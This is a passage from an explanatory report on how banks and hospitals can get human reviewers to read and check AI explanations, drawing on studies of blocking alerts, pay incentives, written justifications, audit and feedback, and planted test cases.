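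The block had a large effect on prescribing. It appeared 194 times, and in 57% of those cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered it. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although a difference between the groups remained at the end.

The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board stopped the trial early. At the start, the board had been so sure of the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from half of the clinicians was ethical.

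The four patients were about one in 13 of the 52 in that group who were involved in an alert. Strom and Schinnar do not claim that the harm outweighed the benefit, since nobody had worked out how many bleeds the alert prevented. The trial does show that a compliance measure can look excellent while patients wait for their medicine. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advises using such blocks "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is a doctor who prescribes isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

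Blocking a decision until someone opens an explanation is much milder than blocking a prescription. The officer is free to decide after one click, so long delays are less likely. Computer security research offers some support for short blocks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which screen elements that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But that research wasn't about AI explanations either, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues also note that people get used to repeated warnings. Changing how a warning looks slows this but doesn't prevent it.

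A bank or hospital that uses a block needs a way to bypass it. If the explanation fails to load, the software should release the decision. In an emergency, a clinician should be able to act first and open the explanation later, perhaps after writing a short reason. The organisation should also check for delays every month, as the researchers in Philadelphia did. Without that check, they would have seen only the improvement in prescribing.

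### Choosing cases for the stronger steps

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In their experiment, the steps made people 19 points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about five points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, the steps improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of the cases where they are used.

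Suppose loan officers at a hypothetical bank reacted in the same way. The bank handles 10,000 applications a year. Its AI is wrong in 8% of them overall, and in 30% of the 1,500 cases where it reports low confidence.

| Cases that receive the step | AI wrong | Extra right decisions when the AI is wrong | Extra wrong decisions when the AI is right | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
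| All 10,000 | 800 | 152 | 460 | −308 |
| The 1,500 with low confidence | 450 | 86 | 53 | +33 |
| The other 8,500 | 350 | 67 | 408 | −341 |

If a missed error costs $2,000 and a wrongful override $500, using the step in every case gains the bank about $74,000 a year before the cost of officers' time. Using it only in the low-confidence cases gains about $145,000 and interrupts officers 85% less often. Officers will react differently from people choosing ingredients, so the bank needs its own figures, but the advantage of using the step selectively does not depend on these exact numbers.

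Low confidence is the easiest signal to use, because many models already produce it. The bank can also vary what the explanation contains according to the AI's confidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe designs that explain the alternatives when confidence is low and only the top prediction when it is high. But an AI can be confident and wrong. The model would not flag the applicant whose employer changed hands, because a recent start date looks like any other. The bank should check past cases to see whether its AI makes more mistakes when it reports low confidence.

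Disagreement between the AI and the officer's first judgement is a more direct signal, because at least one of them must be wrong. The software can let the officer submit at once if the AI agrees with him, and open the explanation automatically if it does not. Rahman and colleagues report that senior clinicians would focus on explanations mainly when the AI's output departed from their expectations, so this arrangement would match what they want. However, the bank has to collect a first judgement in every case, and no explanation will open when the officer and the AI make the same mistake, such as underrating people with gaps in their employment.

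High stakes justify a stronger step even when an error is fairly unlikely. In the earlier example, a wrong approval cost the bank $3,500 and a wrong refusal $500. The bank should also count the applicant's loss, since she could lose a home if refused. If it counted only its own losses, it would interrupt officers mostly before approvals. In a hospital, high-stakes decisions often have to be made quickly, as they did in Philadelphia. When a patient needs treatment within minutes, a short reason on the screen is better than a long question because it takes only seconds to read.

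Clinicians most often said they wanted help with unfamiliar cases. Six of the 14 whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed linked the need for an explanation to the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision. For simpler matters, such as allocating a bed or ordering a routine blood test, explanations were often unnecessary. Junior staff would benefit more than senior staff, and everyone would need explanations less once they trusted the tool. A bank, for example, could apply a stronger step to an officer's first 50 business loans and relax it afterwards.

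The clinicians were giving opinions about a prototype, and none had used AI-driven decision support at work. The prototype's predictions were also correct in both scenarios they saw. Their view that explanations matter less with experience is therefore a risky safety rule, because a familiar tool can still make mistakes, and people who trust it may be the least likely to look for them. The bank should also require officers to open and check the reasons in a small random sample of ordinary cases. This would reveal errors that the other signals miss and stop officers from treating the absence of a warning as proof that the AI is right.

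## Setting pay, targets and time

A loan officer may ignore the reasons for a score even when the bank puts them beside the score and links them to the payslips. Reading them takes his time, but the bank gets nearly all of the benefit. The bank can change this by giving him a larger share of the benefit or paying for his time. In experiments, pay has led people to read more, but it has also led to pointless clicks and avoidance, and several experiments found no detectable effect.

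### The reviewer's private calculation

In the earlier example, opening an explanation was worth $53.30 to the bank, or $54.80 before subtracting the cost of reading time. Suppose the officer's bonus includes 1% of these gains and losses, so he earns about $0.55 on average each time he opens an explanation. The bank also pays him for each application he completes, so the 90 seconds he spends reading cost him $1.50 he could have earned on the next one. He loses about $0.95 each time, or $38 a day if he opens the explanation for all 40 applications.

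He also rarely sees the benefit, because the explanation leads him to catch an error only about once in 31 openings (3.2%). That catch adds $20 to his bonus, but by then he has used about $47 worth of time reading explanations.

| Arrangement | Officer's share of the benefit | His cost of reading | His net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% share, 90 seconds at his own expense | $0.55 | $1.50 | −$0.95 |
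| 3% share | $1.64 | $1.50 | +$0.14 |
| 1% share, reading time paid by the bank | $0.55 | $0 | +$0.55 |
| 1% share, explanation shortened to 30 seconds | $0.55 | $0.50 | +$0.05 |
| 1% share, only cases where the AI is wrong 30% of the time | $2.33 | $1.50 | +$0.83 |

The officer breaks even with a share of about 2.7%. A larger share exposes him to more bad luck, since at 3% one wrong approval that costs the bank $3,500 takes $105 from his pay. Paying him for the reading time avoids this risk, but it works only if he cannot earn more by using those minutes to complete another application.

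Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for a similar choice, between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. A person who wants to earn as much as possible accepts the AI's answer if:

**P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)**

If the effort costs $1.50, a right answer earns $5 and a wrong one costs $15, the last term is 1.50 ÷ 20, or 7.5 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort to him. He is not overestimating the AI, since the formula assumes that he knows both figures.

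### Why better AI makes checking harder to pay for

As an AI improves, a reviewer finds fewer errors for the same amount of reading. Bastani and Cachon called this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) explains that if an employer pays for accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. In the loan example, the payment grows even faster, because wrongful overrides cancel out more of the benefit when errors are rare.

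| AI error rate | Benefit of one opening before reading time | Share the officer needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $54.80 | 2.7% |
| 4% | $22.40 | 6.7% |
| 2% | $6.20 | 24% |

Workers may suddenly stop checking an AI's output. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker accept output they would previously have checked. Soon after each update to its AI, a bank should therefore look at how often staff open the explanations.

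In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI affects its users' effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each, paying them their usual hourly rates plus up to $20 for accuracy. They had to pick applicants with strong mathematical skills, which he had measured using the applicants' scores in an international survey. The recruiters clicked buttons to reveal sections of each CV. He randomly gave them no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The table leaves out the near-perfect AI and adjusts for differences between recruiters.

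| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per CV | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the worse one, but not significantly less than those with no AI. The difference therefore seems to come more from the worse AI making people more careful than from the better one making them careless. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, so a bank that counted only openings would have missed a difference of more than a third in the time people spent looking.

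Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better results from a worse AI, but the evidence is weak. The difference in right decisions was one percentage point and not statistically significant. The group with the worse AI did better on a ten-point scale that also counted confidence, but that difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI made the right decision in about 74% of cases, so they would have done better to copy it every time. They needed to know when to accept the AI's recommendation, and more effort would not necessarily have taught them that.

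### Pay that made loan officers read more

The best evidence that pay can increase reading comes from an experiment on bank lending, although the loan files contained no AI results. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015), 206 loan officers from commercial banks in India assessed real past applications for small business loans in sessions of about an hour. Each session included four applications for loans that borrowers had repaid, one for a loan that had defaulted and one that the original lender had declined.

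The researchers randomly varied the officers' pay. The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for declining an application, and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted. A stronger scheme paid more for good loans and deducted 100 rupees for each default. Another paid 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid. The software recorded which sections of the file each officer opened, such as the balance sheet or the report of a visit to the business.

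Officers opened 0.4 more sections per file under the stronger scheme; the overall average was 5.1. In some sessions, most sections cost 3 rupees each to open, paid from an allowance that officers could otherwise keep. Officers then opened about four sections on average, and the stronger scheme added between 0.8 and 1.2. It also made them 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that went on to default. Profit per approved loan rose by between $149 and $176, far more than the bonuses cost.

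The effect depended on prompt payment. Officers on the stronger bonus bought 1.2 more sections than officers on the basic scheme when paid promptly, but about half a section fewer when Cole and colleagues paid them 90 days later. This is a serious problem for a real lender, which has to wait to see who defaults. Even in this sample of fairly short loans, defaults could take five months to appear. A bank can get round the delay by mixing in old applications with known outcomes and paying for those decisions the same week.

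The bonus for every approval raised the approval rate by about eight percentage points. Officers also gave applicants better risk ratings, although the ratings did not affect the officers' own pay. They did not open significantly fewer sections, so a volume target can distort decisions without showing up in a usage log.

Officers also differed greatly in how many sections they opened. Those at the 75th percentile opened about 45% more than those at the 25th, a larger gap than the stronger scheme produced. Cole and colleagues found signs that career concerns motivated some officers. A bank may therefore already have officers who read carefully for little financial reward, and it should avoid discouraging them.

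### When the same kind of pay leads people to look away

Chan found that a bonus for repayment made people more likely to avoid explanations that touched on race and gender. In India, pay that depended on repayment made loan officers read more. The most likely reason for the difference is how the information could affect the bonus. A balance sheet could help an Indian officer avoid a bad loan and earn more. In Chan's experiment, an explanation that revealed bias could persuade someone to give up the more profitable choice. People on the repayment bonus wanted the prediction more, and it could help them earn the bonus.

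No experiment has tested this account directly. The studies also differ in other ways, since the Indian participants were professionals who could lose money on a default, while Chan's were online workers who could only miss a bonus. If the account is right, a bonus for profitable loans should lead officers to open the financial reasons more often and the check on race and sex less often. The overall opening rate could stay the same even if officers read a worse mix of explanations.

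The bank can reduce this conflict by changing what earns the bonus. It could include test cases in which the AI wrongly marked down an applicant because of race or sex, and pay officers for catching those errors, so that the check helps them earn the bonus. It should also score officers' decisions separately for each group of applicants, because an overall score can hide poor decisions about a small group. In this invented example, an officer reviews 50 test cases with AI errors.

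| Applicants | Errors caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Minority group | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| All cases together | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Average of the two groups | | 65% |

If the bonus requires 75%, this officer earns it on the overall score but misses it on the average of the two groups. However, ten cases are too few to judge one person. An officer who catches 80% of errors in the long run would still catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. The bank should combine several months of results or pay the bonus to a whole team.

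### Who loses when reviewers are busy

Loan officers with good incentives can still lack the time to review applications thoroughly. In *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied about 146,000 loan applications at one of China's largest banks in 2013 and 2014. The 92 officers received a salary plus a bonus that depended on the number of applications they processed and the default rate. An application could include hundreds of pages of supporting documents, but the median review took 18 minutes.

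Software assigned the applications, and officers could not control how many they received. This let the researchers compare decisions on busy and quiet days without careless officers skewing the results by choosing to work faster. They also grouped applicants by social status (such as having a public-sector job) and economic status (such as owning a home).

Reviewers spent about 53% less time on applicants of low social status on the busiest tenth of days than on the least busy tenth, and 38% less on those of high social status. Approval rates for the low-status group fell by about eight percentage points, from an average of 18%. The fall was about ten points when status was measured economically. Approval rates for high-status applicants stayed the same or rose slightly.

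Huang and colleagues explain this much as Bartoš and colleagues explained employers' behaviour, by arguing that officers read a file when it might change their decision. At this bank, a repaid loan earned about 5% a year after funding costs, while a default might lose 60%. An officer who hasn't read the file should therefore decline anyone whose chance of default is above about 8%. Reading it can reveal that such an applicant is safer than average for their group. When officers have less time, they read fewer files and decide more often from the label on the front page.

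The bank did not use an AI score, but a "high risk" label from an AI could easily have the same effect. The researchers could not see who would have repaid, so they do not know how many of the extra refusals were mistakes. An officer with too little time may be making the best choice for the bank when he refuses an applicant without reading the file, but this still harms applicants who are creditworthy.

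Time pressure may also affect how well officers use what they know. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that at a large US credit union, lending decisions that used soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower, led to worse loans when officers were busy. The officer who knows about the takeover of the applicant's employer needs time to connect it with the AI's reasons, and he is least likely to do so on a busy day.

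A bank can work out how far to cut its case quota. If 40 applications fill an officer's eight-hour day, each takes 12 minutes. Adding 90 seconds for the explanation reduces the number to 35. Someone else has to handle the other five, at a cost of about $60 in officer time. If the first officer opens all 35 explanations, the expected benefit is about $1,900. But if he still earns a fee for each application he completes, he may skip the explanations and process 40 as before, so the bank has to remove or cap that fee when it lowers the quota.

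Spreading work more evenly may cost nothing. The Chinese officers had no formal quota, but their workload varied from about 10 applications on a quiet day to 27 on a busy one. Huang and colleagues suggest the bank was probably losing out by distributing applications so unevenly. An organisation should check how many cases its reviewers receive each day, even if the average looks reasonable.

People can also become less likely to reject an AI's output when each rejection creates extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). A bank that asks officers to write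 a justification for every override should expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken.

### Why paying for clicks buys clicks

Paying staff to open explanations could draw their effort away from reading them, which the employer can't measure as easily. A manager might still want to do it because the opening rate is easy to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, a strong reward for those parts draws effort away from the rest.

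Suppose the bank pays the officer $0.50 each time he opens an explanation, on top of his 1% share. If he closes it after two seconds, he spends three cents' worth of time and gains $0.47. If he reads it properly, he loses $0.45. Raising the payment to $2 does not help, because he would then gain $1.97 by clicking and $1.05 by reading. He receives the payment whether or not he reads, so he always earns $0.92 more by just clicking, whatever the bank offers.

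Holstein and colleagues saw something similar when they paid people to think for themselves. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants could accept an AI's suggested answer or choose to solve it themselves. One group earned six pence for any right answer. A second earned three pence for a right answer, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the picture. A third could earn a six-pence bonus for solving, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence.

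| | No bonus for solving | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only when the AI had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Right answers, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, pictures that people do better than AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

The bonus on every picture greatly reduced direct acceptance, but many participants went to the next screen and entered the AI's answer anyway. Several said they did this to collect the money. Some may have reached the same answer independently, but that would not explain why entering the AI's answer on that screen became so much more common. A manager who looked only at direct acceptance would have thought the bonus had worked.

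The bonus limited to low-confidence cases looks more promising. It fits the loan calculation, in which even a 1% share made reading worthwhile when the AI was wrong 30% of the time. The changes in accuracy are less certain than the changes in behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report that the accuracy changes were statistically significant after weighting the data, but a one-point difference between groups of 60 people could easily be chance. People with this bonus also found the work more demanding and completed fewer pictures.

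### Bonuses that made no difference

Beck and colleagues also offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The average participant could expect only about seven pence from it, on top of £1.95 for the task. The researchers suggest that the prize may have seemed too small or out of reach, and that people were already trying their best. Participants caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus cannot make up for knowledge that a reviewer lacks, so a bank in this position should train its officers first.

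*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports another null result. The researchers paid people a bonus for correctly rating an AI's output, and some of them had help from a second AI. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce overreliance. It did seem to help people who worked without assistance on harder examples, but the effect was barely significant (p = .049). The paper cites earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which larger payments did reduce overreliance. Payment for accuracy therefore works only in some tasks, and a bank cannot assume that the Indian result will apply to its own AI explanations.

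### Choosing what to pay for

Paying officers for the errors they catch is better than paying them for opening explanations, but the bank also has to deduct pay when they override correct results. Suppose it pays $20 for each AI error caught. An officer who overrides every result on 40 applications would catch about 3.2 errors and earn $64. If the bank also deducts $5 for each correct result overridden, he would lose $184 on the rest. Both amounts are 1% of what the bank gains or loses in each case, so the officer weighs the two mistakes as the bank does.

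For ordinary applications, the bank may not know for months whether an override was right. Planted cases solve this, and they also keep errors common enough to be worth looking for as the AI improves. If one case in 50 is planted, the officer needs a bonus of about $119 for each one he catches to make up the $0.95 he loses by reading each explanation. At the earlier catch rate of 65%, this costs the bank about $1.55 per application. The bank must also plant cases in which the AI is right and deduct pay for overriding those, or the officer can collect every bonus by overriding the AI every time.

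| Option | What it gives the officer a reason to do | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per opening | Click | He earns more if he does not read | No direct test, but a bonus for solving pictures led people to copy the AI |
| Pay for errors caught | Look for mistakes | He overrides too much unless false alarms cost him | Penalties for bad loans increased reading in India, but two bonuses for checking AI output had no clear effect |
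| Pay for decision quality across groups | Check for unfair treatment as well | The bank needs many test cases for each group | Untested |
| Fixed pay | Nothing in particular | He gains nothing by reading | Chan's participants avoided explanations less than those on a repayment bonus, but about half still did |
| Lower case quota | Read, if he already wants to | He may use the time for something else | Officers in China read more on quiet days, but nobody varied the quota |

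The bank should first give officers enough time. A bonus for careful work will achieve little if an officer has to finish late to earn it, and it may lead him to neglect the applicants who seem least likely to qualify. Fixed pay with enough time is a sensible starting point where the bank cannot yet measure good decisions, because it at least removes the reason to avoid an uncomfortable explanation. If officers still don't open useful explanations, the bank can add a small, prompt bonus based on planted cases, limited at first to decisions where the AI has low confidence.

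## Making reviewers answerable for how they decide

A loan officer who has time to read the AI's reasons may still skip them if he knows nobody will ask how he decided. The bank can make him accountable, so that he expects to explain his decisions to someone who may praise or criticise him. In a large medical trial, clinicians prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to give written reasons or saw how they compared with colleagues. The trial did not involve AI, and a bank that copied its rules unchanged could push officers towards the AI's mistakes.

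### Judging the decision or its result

Under process accountability, the bank judges the officer on how he reached a decision, for example whether he checked the payslips. Under outcome accountability, it judges him on how the decision turned out, such as whether the borrower repaid.

Outcomes depend partly on luck. An officer who checks everything and approves a loan with a 5% chance of default will sometimes see it default, and he then looks worse than a colleague who approved a riskier loan without checking it and saw it repaid. Wrongful refusals never show up in the results, so an officer who fears blame can protect himself by refusing. Officers also weigh the effort of checking, which judging by results ignores. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, this mismatch leads some rational workers to hand too much to the AI.

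Experimental psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review the experiments on its benefits, but they also think this research has blind spots. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in an earlier review that accountability makes people more careful and self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, because those who learn this afterwards tend to defend what they decided. The person they answer to should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. That person's opinion about the right answer should also be unknown, because people who can guess it tend to adopt it.

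Process accountability may also help less with complicated cases. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, but not in tasks where the clues had to be read in combination. A loan file contains both kinds of problem. Missed payments count against almost any applicant, but the significance of six months in a job depends on whether it followed a dismissal or a takeover.

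People who use automated aids can miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow the aid without checking it against other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced this automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts this finding with a study of clinical software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did.

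The result seems to conflict with the case for process accountability, because accuracy is an outcome. The likely explanation is that a careful participant can find the right answer to a laboratory task, whereas a careful loan officer can approve a sound loan that still defaults. A bank can therefore judge officers on accuracy in planted cases, where it knows the right answer, and on their process everywhere else.

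### Written reasons

The strongest field evidence comes from primary care. Meeker and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to combinations of three measures, or to none, for 18 months. The measures targeted antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not cure. The first was a prompt for clinicians to type a reason whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for such an infection. The reason appeared in the patient's record unless the clinician cancelled the prescription. The second was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were a "top performer". The third was a pop-up that suggested other treatments.

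Inappropriate prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points with written reasons and 16 with the emails. It also fell by 11 points in the control practices, so Meeker and colleagues credited written reasons with about 7 points and the emails with about 5. The pop-up had no statistically significant effect. Medical Xpress' *Without a nudge, old prescribing habits die hard for clinicians* (2017) describes the 18- and 16-point falls as reductions compared with the control group, which is impossible because the control practices finished at about 14%.

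*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a small pilot study, found that the prescribing rate for infections that did not warrant antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. The fall had no significant link to any of the three interventions tested. Clinicians may have prescribed less simply because they were in a study, and all of them had also taken a short training module. A bank that introduces written reasons and sees better decisions therefore needs a comparison group before it attributes the improvement to the written reasons.

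The researchers then switched the measures off and looked again a year later.

| Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing | When the measures ended | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Emails comparing clinicians with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control practices | about 14% | about 12% |

The advantage of written reasons over the control practices shrank from about eight points to two. The emails kept about six of their nine points, and *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, 2017) reports that this difference was still statistically significant. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing had become part of the professional self-image of the clinicians who received emails, whereas written reasons depended on a prompt that had been removed. An organisation that wants the benefit of written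 reasons will probably need to keep asking for them.

A newer trial used the same idea against unnecessary tests. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. Both groups received brief training, and one group also received alerts about prostate tests for men aged 76 or older, urine tests without a specific reason for women aged 65 or older, and overly aggressive diabetes treatment in patients aged 75 or older. Clinicians who went ahead with either kind of test had to give a reason. If they gave none, the software wrote "No justification given" in the patient's chart.

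After 18 months, the yearly rate of prostate testing was 8.7 per 100 patients lower than it would have been with training alone, and the rate of urine testing was 5.5 lower. Diabetes overtreatment, where the alert did not ask for a reason, was only 1.4 lower. This suggests that asking for a reason mattered, but the evidence is weak because the alerts also described harms and colleagues' habits, and changing a patient's medicine is harder than skipping a test. Most of the difference in prostate testing came from a rise in the control group, while the rate in the group with alerts hardly changed.

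Persell and colleagues also found slightly more patients with poorly controlled blood sugar among those previously overtreated (0.47 more per 100). Efforts to reduce one kind of mistake can therefore increase the opposite kind. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), prostate testing rose again and the small diabetes benefit disappeared in the year after the alerts ended, but the reduction in urine testing lasted.

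### Why asking only about overrides favours the AI

In both trials, clinicians had to explain themselves only when they departed from the guideline. That was reasonable because the guideline was usually right. A bank that asks officers for reasons only when they override the AI puts the same pressure on them to follow it, but its AI is wrong in 8% of cases.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, the officer's bonus pays him $20 for each AI error he catches and costs him $5 for each correct result he overrides. He gains by overriding whenever he thinks the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, since 0.20 × $20 equals 0.80 × $5. If the bank makes him spend two minutes justifying each override, and that time is worth $2 to him, the threshold rises to 28%. If his reason also stays on file, and he would pay $10 to avoid the embarrassment of a failed override, the threshold rises to 49%,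 so he will accept a result that he thinks has a one in three chance of being wrong.

Beck and colleagues saw the same tendency among online workers, who missed more of an AI's errors when each rejection created extra work. The remedy is to ask the officer for an equally long reason when he accepts the AI's result. Both choices then take the same two minutes, and accepting an error can embarrass him too. If that embarrassment is also worth $10 to him, the threshold falls to 33%. It stays above 20% because the two mistakes embarrass him equally, while a missed error costs the bank four times as much as a wrongful override. Managers should therefore also criticise missed errors more heavily.

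The reason should name the part of the explanation that mattered most and the document the officer checked it against. For an override, he might write "Six months in job, but payslips show a takeover and the same work for five and a half years", and for an acceptance, "Three missed payments, confirmed in credit file." Either line would be hard to write without opening the explanation, and a manager can check both against the file in a minute.

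An officer who spends two minutes writing a reason for each of 40 applications spends 80 minutes a day on it, so the bank may want reasons for only a random tenth of cases, which takes eight minutes. If officers know in advance which cases these are, they may read carefully only in those. If the bank tells them from the start that it will ask about some cases, but identifies those cases only after they have decided, they have a motive to read carefully every time, though they may invent a justification afterwards. Identifying the cases afterwards is probably better if the reason has to cite a document, because an invented justification is then easier to expose.

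### Comparison with peers

The antibiotic emails used a measure on which lower was clearly better. On the common measures of AI review, neither higher nor lower is clearly better. A bank that ranks officers by how often they open explanations will get more clicks but not necessarily more reading, just as it would if it paid for clicks. Ranking by override rate is worse, since a high rate can reflect either care or distrust. It would be better to rank officers on planted cases, scored as they are for the bonus.

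Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the 2026 edition of a large review of medical trials, links bigger improvements to feedback that compares staff with top performers or a fixed benchmark. Comparing them with the average of all colleagues had no significant effect. One reason may be that the half of staff who are above average could take the comparison as permission to carry on as they are.

As with bonuses, a handful of planted cases is too few to judge one person. A monthly email that calls an officer a top performer based on five cases rewards luck, and officers who notice will stop taking it seriously. A quarterly comparison is less dramatic, but it is more accurate because it covers more cases.

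### Regular audit with feedback

In audit and feedback, someone measures a person's work against a standard and then discusses the result with them. Cochrane's review covers 292 randomised studies, mostly of doctors and mostly about prescribing or ordering tests, with evidence up to June 2020. Across the 177 studies that compared audit and feedback with none, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points and the mean, weighted by study size, was 6.2. If 60% of a bank's files met its standard, an average effect would raise this to about 66%. However, a quarter of the outcomes did not improve or got worse.

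The design of an audit and its feedback seems to make a considerable difference. Audits had larger effects when they measured individuals rather than teams, when a respected colleague gave the feedback, when it was spoken as well as written, and when it came with a specific plan. They also helped more where initial performance was poor. Many organisations do not design their feedback this way. Of the 18 clinical dashboards that Bucalon and colleagues reviewed, 12 were mainly for teams and only four for individual clinicians.

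Contrary to Cochrane's expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. This finding comes from comparing studies, so it may reflect the kinds of problem that researchers chose to tackle repeatedly. It is not a good reason to stop after one audit, especially as the effects of the antibiotic measures faded after the measures ended.

At the bank, a senior officer could read ten of a colleague's recent files each month, five where he accepted the AI's result and five where he overrode it. She would check whether his reasons match the documents and then agree one change with him, such as opening the payslips whenever the AI counts a short time in a job against an applicant. She should not know how the loans turned out, because a default makes almost any approval look careless. If she picks only loans that went bad, the audit becomes outcome accountability, and officers will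 learn to refuse more applicants.

### Planted cases

Airport security services routinely use planted cases. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software displays a message saying that the threat was fictional. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise go a whole career without seeing one. The planted images give screeners threats to find and let managers measure how often they find them.

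In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested 813 managers in finance and human resources by giving them 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Managers who believed an AI tool had drafted the documents scored 0.48 on average, where 1 means finding every error and flagging nothing else. The managers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert than usual, but the time limit may have lowered their scores.

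To plant a case, the bank can take an old application with a known answer, change the identifying details and put it in the officer's queue with a wrong AI result. The software has to remove the case before anyone sends a letter or pays out money. The bank should tell officers that it plants cases, but not which ones, and give them the answer soon after they decide each one. As with the bonus, it should also plant cases with correct AI results. Officers will learn to recognise planted cases if they all look alike, for instance if they always contain a wrong date.

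In this invented example, an officer handles 40 applications a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, so he sees 40 planted errors in 50 working days.

| Planted error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Employment date wrong after a takeover | 10 | 10 |
| Same debt counted twice | 10 | 9 |
| Training programme mistaken for unemployment | 10 | 6 |
| Applicant marked down because of her sex | 10 | 1 |
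| Total | 40 | 26 (65%) |

A result of 26 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 78%, which is the range of long-run detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. The bank can conclude that he misses a substantial share of errors like these, but not that he is worse than a colleague who caught 30. Catching 30 in the next 50 days would not prove that he had improved either, because a rise from 65% to 75% is well within the range of chance. To detect a rise of that size reliably, the bank would need about 330 planted errors in each period, which is realistic for a team but not for one person. Even 40 out of 40 would be compatible with missing about 7% of such errors in the long run.

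The breakdown by type of error is more useful than the total. Ten cases is a small sample, but an officer who catches only one of ten errors of the same kind almost certainly misses more than half of such errors. The total also depends on the mix of cases the bank chose. If most of the AI's real errors involve misread employment gaps, his detection rate at work may be nearer 60%. The test also cannot measure whether he would notice a kind of mistake that the bank didn't plant.

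A detection rate also cannot show whether the explanation helped. To find out, the bank could hide the explanation in a random half of the planted cases. Each officer would then have only 20 cases with the explanation and 20 without, but 20 officers together would have 400 of each, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

### A named person responsible

An officer may take less care to avoid a mistake if he thinks of it as the AI's. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that people who use AI feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions. The simplest response is to put a person's name on every decision, but some companies are instead giving the AI a name.

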